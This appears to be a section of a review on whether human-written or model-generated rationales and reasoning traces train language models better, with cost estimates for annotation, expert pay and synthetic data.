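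Du and colleagues offer two explanations. Several people wrote the human solutions in different styles, and 50 examples may be too few for a model to learn from such a mixture. People also tend to write up a solution after finding it, so the text gives conclusions before the steps that led to them. An attempt to correct this order in the last human version failed, possibly because a person who already knows the answer cannot reconstruct the false starts. Having a model edit the solutions more than doubled accuracy and cut the text by more than half. This result fits the explanation about inconsistent style and resembles the rewriting experiment in *Shape of Thought*.

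Similarity to the student may also have helped, because QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B come from the same family. But being from the same family can't be essential, since the student in *s1* was also a Qwen model and learned well from Gemini's traces. Gemini and QwQ do both write out a search as it happens, including the dead ends.

### Rewriting a teacher's traces in the student's style

More recently, Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 coding examples from Fable 5, an Anthropic model. One copy trained on the traces that came with the examples, and another trained on the same answers with new traces in the style of the Qwen family.

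To write these, Wang first took 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max and trained a Qwen model to fill in the missing trace from the rest of the conversation, including the answer. Wang then trained a second model to tell real traces from generated ones, and trained the first to write traces that the second would classify as real. The resulting system worked backwards from Fable 5's answers, much as STaR works backwards from a hint. Wang did the same with answers from GPT-6.1-SOL, an OpenAI model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two programming tests.

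| Source of traces | Source of answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Written in Qwen style | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| An earlier method for inferring traces | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Written in Qwen style | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.2 | 60.1 |

The student scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher when trained on the new traces than when trained on Fable 5's. On three general tests that the student answered without reasoning, the choice of training set made almost no difference. Wang suspects the student learns more easily from a familiar style, but concedes that the comparison doesn't separate style from other differences between the traces.

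Caution is also needed because Wang trained each student only once and the scores moved a lot during training. The student with Fable 5's traces scored 66.5 per cent on HumanEval+ partway through, fell to 33.5 and recovered to 64.6, a swing far larger than the final gap. Wang also writes that the strongest models now return only an answer or a short summary of their reasoning. If the public Fable 5 collection contains such summaries, the new traces may have been fuller as well as more familiar. The student with Qwen3.8-Max's traces did much worse even though those traces were genuinely in the family's style, which suggests that a familiar style can't make up for all other differences between traces. The answers differed in that case too.

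*Weasel* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that carry out tasks on websites. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on another author's traces could make it perform worse than before training. The remedy was to keep the expert's actions and have the model write its own reason for each.

### Reasoning without written examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero goes furthest in using a model's own text, because its developers gave it no rationales to imitate after pretraining. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), they trained the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers and proper formatting. The model wrote several responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. During training, its responses grew longer and more accurate. It also began to revisit earlier steps, a behavior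 that *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) links to phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively".

So a model can learn to reason at length without anyone showing it how. It still depends on human writing, because the base model had already trained on a vast amount of it, and the results from *LIMO* suggest how much this preparation matters. The method also needs problems whose answers a program can check.

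R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the released model on thousands of examples written in a conversational style closer to human thinking, before further reinforcement learning. These examples served mainly to make the reasoning readable.

### Why the result changed after 2022

The early and late experiments seem to contradict each other because they tested rationales from different kinds of models. In 2022, the machine-written rationales came from a small T5 trained on crowd workers' rationales, so it was unlikely to write better ones. By 2025, they came from models with tens of billions of parameters that could solve many of the problems, and researchers could sample dozens of solutions and discard those with wrong answers.

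The models also used the text differently. T5 received a rationale as part of the question, so the content mattered and the style probably mattered less. In the later experiments, the student model had to learn to produce the text, word by word. An expert's elegant proof that is ideal to read may still be a poor example to imitate if it leaves out the search that led to it.

The student models also changed. A human explanation can teach a model a fact it lacks, but Qwen2.5-32B already knew most of the mathematics it needed and did not tend to reason at length. Traces from a reasoning model can teach a model to do this even when their answers are wrong, as Yu and colleagues argued.

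These studies don't show that human-written reasoning is inherently worse. Their human texts were crowd workers' one-line remarks, competition solutions written for readers, and a group of volunteers' worked solutions to 50 problems. Nobody has tested several thousand reasoning traces that experts recorded in a consistent style while solving the problems, and the price of producing them is an obvious reason.

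### Where nobody can check the answer

Nearly all the successes of synthetic text come from tasks with an answer key. STaR and R1-Zero depend on one directly. Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing the key with the model's most frequent answer, and the results were much worse. A legal opinion or a difficult medical judgement may have no key, and a fluent rationale for a bad conclusion would pass any filter that checked only form. In such cases, an expert's explanation can supply information that the model has no other way to get.

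This claim rests mostly on argument, since none of these studies compares human and synthetic rationales on a task without checkable answers. *SARA* (2026) comes fairly close. It trained audio models to explain whether a recording of speech was fake, where the label is known but nobody can easily check the reasoning. Starting from 100 AI-written explanations worked better than starting from 100 human ones. But the AI-written set drew on categories from an earlier study of how people judge such recordings, and the paper describes expert annotation as more reliable for diagnosis.

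Human solutions are also useful for problems that the teacher model can't solve. Gemma-2-27B-IT made 64 attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and found right answers to 5,809. The human solutions covered the other 1,691 too, and Gemma-2-9B scored best when it was trained on human solutions that a model had rewritten.

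## What human-written explanations cost and what the same money buys

Buying a written explanation means paying for more than the writing. Someone has to check it, and the buyer usually pays for explanations that fail the check as well as for those that pass. The cost $C$ of one usable rationale is therefore

$$C = \frac{t_w\,p_w + t_r\,p_r}{a}$$

Here $t_w$ and $t_r$ are the hours spent writing and reviewing, $p_w$ and $p_r$ are the writer's and reviewer's hourly pay, and $a$ is the share of rationales the reviewer accepts.

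### A worked example

Suppose a writer takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, a reviewer takes 6 minutes at $100 an hour, and the reviewer accepts 75 per cent of the rationales. These figures are all assumptions. Writing costs $20 and review costs $10, so each attempt costs $30 and each accepted rationale costs $40. A set of 10,000 accepted rationales costs $400,000. If the reviewer accepted only half, the same set would cost $600,000.

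The formula assumes that the buyer discards rejected rationales, but repairing them is cheaper. If five more minutes of writing and a second review could fix every rejected rationale, the average cost would be $33.75. The formula also leaves out fixed costs, such as recruiting and training writers, drafting instructions and finding the questions. These add the most per rationale when the set is small.

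Twenty minutes is also far too short for some kinds of rationale. The detailed solutions that Du and colleagues' volunteers wrote ran to about 3,000 tokens, or perhaps 2,000 words. Typing that much at 30 words a minute takes over an hour, even without pausing to think. With the other inputs unchanged, one usable trace would cost about $102, and 5,000 would cost more than half a million dollars.

### How much time a rationale adds

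Annotators who have read and labelled an example have already done part of the work of explaining it. In an early timing experiment, people took about twice as long to classify film reviews when they also highlighted the phrases that supported their judgment. One highlighted review would therefore cost about as much as two reviews with only labels. Highlighting is worth the extra money only if it teaches a model more than a second labelled review would.

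Writing a free-text rationale takes longer than highlighting, so it has to improve the model more to be worth the money. Hsieh and colleagues' distillation results suggest roughly how much a buyer could pay. On e-SNLI, their student model trained with rationales needed only 12.5 per cent of the examples to beat one trained on all of them with labels alone. An example with a rationale could therefore cost up to eight times as much as one with only a label before the labels became the better buy. The limit is four times on ANLI, where the student needed 25 per cent of the data. It is only 1.33 times on CommonsenseQA and 1.25 times on SVAMP, so even a rationale that doubled the annotator's time would be a poor purchase on either dataset.

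A large model wrote those rationales, so the limits apply to human-written ones only if they are as useful as the model's. The calculation also assumes that more questions are available to label. If a hospital has only 300 records of a rare disease, it can't buy more labels, and explanations may be the only way to get more out of those records.

### What is known about pay and checking

In their review of 65 explanation datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović list who wrote each set and how large it is. For three well-known sets, they also describe how the creators checked the work. The review helps estimate how much work fails a check, but not the time or the wage in the formula, because its tables don't list hours or pay.

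For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues compiled 56 templates of uninformative explanations and replaced the 11 per cent of explanations in the dataset that closely matched one. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.62 per cent overall and 19.55 per cent for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second. If those errors remained after the replacements, the project had to collect about 1.23 explanations for every correct one.

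CoS-E spent almost nothing on checking, and many uninformative rationales got into the dataset as a result. Software in the browser confirmed that each worker had highlighted a word in the question, written at least four words and not simply copied the question or an answer. The phrase "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, passed these checks and appears 529 times in the second version. "Health complications" appears 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. These phrases make up more than a tenth of the dataset's 10,962 rationales.

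More money went into supervising the workers who wrote VCR, a set of about 290,000 explained questions about images. They had to pass a qualifying exam, and the lead researcher reviewed work every 48 hours. Trusted workers then rated about one task in 50, and the researchers dropped people with low ratings. In the worked example, reviewing one rationale in 50 would cut the average review cost from $10 to 20 cents per rationale. Sampling like this finds careless writers but leaves most of the individual mistakes by good writers in the data.

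Hiring only a few writers would make supervision easier, but a model may then learn their personal habits. Wiegreffe and Marasović raise this concern about e-SNLI and give an average of 860 explanations per worker. That figure looks like a mistake, since 6,325 workers wrote about 570,000 explanations, or roughly 90 each.

### What experts earn

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed-matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120 to help train AI systems. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports these figures, citing Bloomberg. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*, also citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models.

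Typical pay is lower. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, said in late 2025 that its average pay was above $85 an hour, according to Fast Company Middle East. English-language writers at Mindrift, another such company, earn up to $25 an hour, according to Built In.

The table applies these rates to the worked example, leaving the 20 minutes of writing, the $10 review and the 75 per cent acceptance rate unchanged.

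| Writer and hourly pay | One usable rationale | 10,000 usable rationales |
|---|---|---|
| English-language writer, $25 | $24 | $244,000 |
| Worked example, $60 | $40 | $400,000 |
| Average Mercor expert, $85 | $51 | $511,000 |
| Software engineer, $120 | $67 | $667,000 |
| Condensed-matter physicist, $170 | $89 | $889,000 |
| Civil rights attorney, $400 | $191 | $1,911,000 |

The cost in the last row is probably too low, because a reviewer earning $100 an hour may not be able to judge the work of an attorney earning $400. If the reviewer also earned $400 an hour, a usable rationale would cost $231. The rates presumably also exclude any markup the recruiting company charges the AI developer.

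Advertised rates vary widely for similar work. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, listed a median rate for roles in law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. Actual earnings can be lower still. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers for the company Outlier report that most of their training and meetings are unpaid. Counting that time, one worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour, and one in the United States less than $5. Unpaid time lowers the cost calculated with the formula by shifting part of it to the workers.

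A large AI company could afford any of these totals. Mercor says it pays its experts more than $1.5 million a day, so the $400,000 in the worked example is about a quarter of one day's payments. A university research group would find $400,000 much harder to raise.

### Reviewing long traces

A long record of AI agents working on a task takes more than six minutes to check, though six minutes may be enough for a paragraph. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding the errors in such records, assuming pay of $20 an hour.

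For the Who&When dataset, three experts identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They worked independently, then discussed uncertain cases, and then checked one another's labels. The work took a combined 84.3 hours for 184 traces, or 27.5 minutes and about $9.20 per trace. Each expert therefore spent about nine minutes on a trace, although Ma and colleagues describe the 27.5 minutes as time per annotator.

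TRAIL, another dataset, used a slower process. One person spent an average of 35 minutes on each trace, and four more rounds of verification took 20 minutes each, for a total of 115 minutes, or about $38. At the $100 an hour assumed for reviewers in the worked example, reviewing a trace would cost $46 by the first method and $192 by TRAIL's. Both cost more than the $40 for writing, checking and replacing a short rationale.

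Software can do some of this work for much less. For a third dataset, OpenAI's o1 labelled the failures at an average cost of $1.80 per trace, and people labelled a subset as a check. Ma and colleagues built their own tasks from smaller ones with known answers, so a program can label every step at almost no extra cost. Building the tasks still takes work, and the method works only where a program can determine the right answer.

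### If every author were paid

Rationales are a tiny part of the text that goes into a language model. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what developers would have to pay people to write the rest from scratch, for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024.

The estimate is deliberately low. It is based on a writing speed of 30 words a minute, with no pauses to think, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. At that rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

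Even so, Kandpal and Raffel estimate that the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model they studied. They summarise the range as 10 to 1,000 times, although their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000. Several recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion. For three of the ten companies they examined, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

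Their argument is about what developers owe authors and doesn't depend on whether paying them would produce better models. The estimate also shows the difference in scale between the two kinds of data. No company could easily pay professional rates for all its general training text, but many could pay for 10,000 explanations.

### Human and synthetic data on the same budget

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and synthetic preference data on the same budget. Most comparisons of human and synthetic data use the same number of examples of each, which hides the difference in price. Each example in the study has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, but no rationale for the choice, so the results are only indirect evidence about explanations.

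The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the better responses. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains on both responses with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(y^{+}) - r(y^{-})\,]\bigr), \qquad r(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the better and worse responses. The model in training gives a response probability $p_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before this stage gives it $p_0$, so $r(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made that response. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

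Banerjee and colleagues used an estimated price of $1.30 per human-written example throughout. The estimate comes from an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or about $1.30 to $1.55 each. None of their main human datasets has a known price, and one consists of Reddit comments that nobody paid for.

An eight-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and both responses for the synthetic data, taking on a different persona for each opening message. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared each pair of responses 32 times, and the majority result became the label. At commercial prices, this cost $0.0102 per example for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, nearly all of it for judging. For the whole helpfulness set, writing cost $15.56 and judging cost $1,052.67.

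The table shows what each budget buys.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each kind of data. A separate model then compared each trained model's responses with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the separate model chose the trained model's response.

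Most of the helpfulness improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, Llama and Qwen stopped improving, and Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at $1,000. HelpSteer3, the best of the human datasets, had hardly any effect at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 72 per cent with synthetic data and 59 per cent with $13,000 of human data. Small amounts of human data lowered Qwen's win rate, from 41 per cent to 20 per cent at $300, and it took about $7,800 of human data to bring it back to 41 per cent.

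Human data had caught up with synthetic data on helpfulness by $13,000. That is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well, less than the roughly two orders of magnitude the researchers describe. They tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could have caught up at a much lower budget.

The table also allows a rough comparison per example, since $13,000 of human data contains about as many examples as $100 of synthetic helpfulness data. On helpfulness, the human examples were competitive when the numbers were equal, so their main disadvantage was price. On summarisation, the human examples did worse than the synthetic ones even when there were twice as many of them, so a lower wage wouldn't have solved the problem.

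In nearly every case, mixing human and synthetic data did worse than using the better of the two alone. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, which was so cheap that synthetic examples outnumbered human ones even at 99 per cent. For Llama on summarisation, every mixture scored between 52 and 56 per cent, lower than either source alone. Each mixture combined the two sources in a single training run. The researchers didn't test other arrangements, such as adding a few human examples chosen to correct the weaknesses of a model trained on synthetic data.

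Human-written data was not always good, either. Training on SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Its preference labels come from users' votes, and comments gain votes by being funny or visible early as well as by being helpful.

A model chose the winners and might favour text from other models, which casts some doubt on the scoring. Two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task as a check. On helpfulness, they agreed with the model 72 and 76 per cent of the time and with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time, so it isn't clear that people would see the same gap in quality.

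The budget at which human data catches up doesn't apply to rationales. The $13,000 that bought 10,000 human preference labels would buy only 325 usable rationales at $40 each. But *LIMO* and *s1* produced large gains with only about a thousand long traces, so a buyer may need far fewer rationales than preference labels.

### What the synthetic price leaves out

A synthetic rationale looks even cheaper than a synthetic preference label. In mid-2026, output from Qwen-3-32B cost $0.59 per million tokens on the price list that Banerjee and colleagues used. At that rate, a 3,000-token trace costs about a fifth of a cent. Sampling 64 solutions to each problem, as Chandra and colleagues did, would cost about 11 cents a problem, or roughly $1,100 for 10,000 problems. Rationales from the strongest models cost more, but still far less than human ones would.

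That price covers running the teacher model but not creating it. The cost of creating it doesn't matter to most buyers, because the teacher already exists, but it does matter to a developer who needs a better teacher than any on the market. It also matters to Kandpal and Raffel's argument, because the teacher learned to write from text whose writers mostly received no payment.

Generating and checking synthetic data can also be very wasteful. In *SAP*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated examples of a model using software tools over several turns of conversation. About 89 per cent of these passed the checks, but only 50 per cent did when they removed the step that planned each conversation in advance. They also ran every tool call in a working copy of the software, which they describe as slow and expensive.

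A high pass rate doesn't guarantee useful data. Tian and colleagues' system normally labels where each value in a tool call should come from, such as the result of an earlier call. Without these labels, 92 per cent of the examples passed, slightly more than with them, but none reused a result from an earlier turn. Models trained without the labels scored 24.0 per cent on a test of tool use, compared with 30.4 per cent for models trained with them. The acceptance rate in the cost formula has the same weakness for human work, since a reviewer may accept many rationales that don't help a model learn.

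The student also learns the teacher's errors. Filtering by answer removes some of them, but it also removes every problem the teacher can't solve, and those are often the ones the student most needs to learn.

A single teacher also tends to repeat itself. Banerjee and colleagues suspect this is why their synthetic data stopped helping, since one small model wrote all of it and another judged it. As Olmo's win rate fell, the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. A stronger teacher, or several, might extend the gains. Human writers can be repetitive too. Even after the rewriting, most e-SNLI explanations followed one of 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y".

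### The case for paying people

*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies pay scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard questions. People who hold different ethical positions would also play the part of the assistant in long recorded conversations. The post argues that model-written documents are less varied and have a recognisable style, and that companies already pay professionals to demonstrate much more mundane skills. Companies could keep some of the writing out of training and use it for testing.

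The post suggests at least two gigabytes of text but gives no cost. Two gigabytes is about 330 million English words. If scholars write 500 finished words an hour and earn Mercor's average of $85 an hour, the text would cost about $57 million before any review. A much smaller set might be enough, since Kutasov and colleagues succeeded with only 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas. On the same assumptions, 3 million tokens of human writing would cost about $380,000.

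Their experiment also weakens the case for the proposal, because Claude wrote all of that advice. The post contains no evidence that scholars would do better. Writers from many traditions would also write in many styles, and Du and colleagues suspected that varied styles were one reason their volunteers' solutions failed to help. A model could rewrite the text in a consistent style, but that might remove much of the variety the company hired the scholars to provide.

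The proposal is still worth testing, because there is no list of correct answers that a program could use to check moral reasoning. A company that relies on one model to write, judge and revise the text therefore has no independent way to notice what that model consistently gets wrong. Scholars who disagree with one another could expose such errors. Even if their writing turned out to be poor training material, the company could still use it to test models trained on other text.

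### Where human effort may be best spent

The prices above make it possible to compare what $400,000 buys. The figures for checking assume reviewers on $100 an hour.

| Purchase | Approximate quantity |
|---|---|
| Usable rationales from the worked example | 10,000 |
| Usable rationales from attorneys on $400 an hour, with reviewers on the same pay | 1,700 |
| Six-minute checks of short rationales | 40,000 |
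| Reviews of agent traces by TRAIL's method | 2,100 |
| Human preference labels at $1.30 | 308,000 |
| Problems with 64 synthetic traces each, from Qwen-3-32B | 3.5 million |

Paying people to write thousands of rationales is hard to justify where a program can check the answers. A few good examples may be enough to get a model to write its own. Ten were enough for STaR on CommonsenseQA. People can also write principles that a model applies many times, as with OpenAI's safety rules and Anthropic's constitution, which each shaped a large amount of synthetic reasoning. Software can also reuse experts' work to check reasoning. In one dataset that Ma and colleagues describe, experts wrote down the expected course of events for each of 637 prompts, and software used their descriptions to label 5,169 traces.

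People can also edit drafts of explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend this over having people write explanations from scratch or only accept or reject them. They cite an experiment outside explanation research in which having people edit sentences instead of writing new ones reduced the accidental patterns that models use as shortcuts. A model can write each draft for a fraction of a cent, so almost all of the cost would be the editor's time. If an editor paid $100 an hour took six minutes to repair or approve each draft, 10,000 explanations would cost $100,000, a quarter of the price in the worked example.

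A fluent draft can persuade its editor, as models' traces persuaded readers in the experiment by Kambhampati's group. Some faults, including many that Puduppully and colleagues found, show up only when a reader goes back to the problem. Editors may therefore need to work out their own answer before reading the draft, which takes longer and removes some of the saving from editing.

The most expensive experts are probably best used for judgments that no program can verify, such as whether a legal argument would persuade a court or which of two risky treatments suits a patient. Here a label alone gives a model little to learn from, and a model's own explanation may be convincing but wrong. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise having the same person give both the judgment and the explanation where possible, because people asked to justify someone else's answer may disagree with it and guess at the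 reasons. They also note that even after training, people struggle to explain some judgments, such as whether someone is lying or will commit another crime. Paying experts $400 an hour to explain such judgments would mostly buy plausible text.
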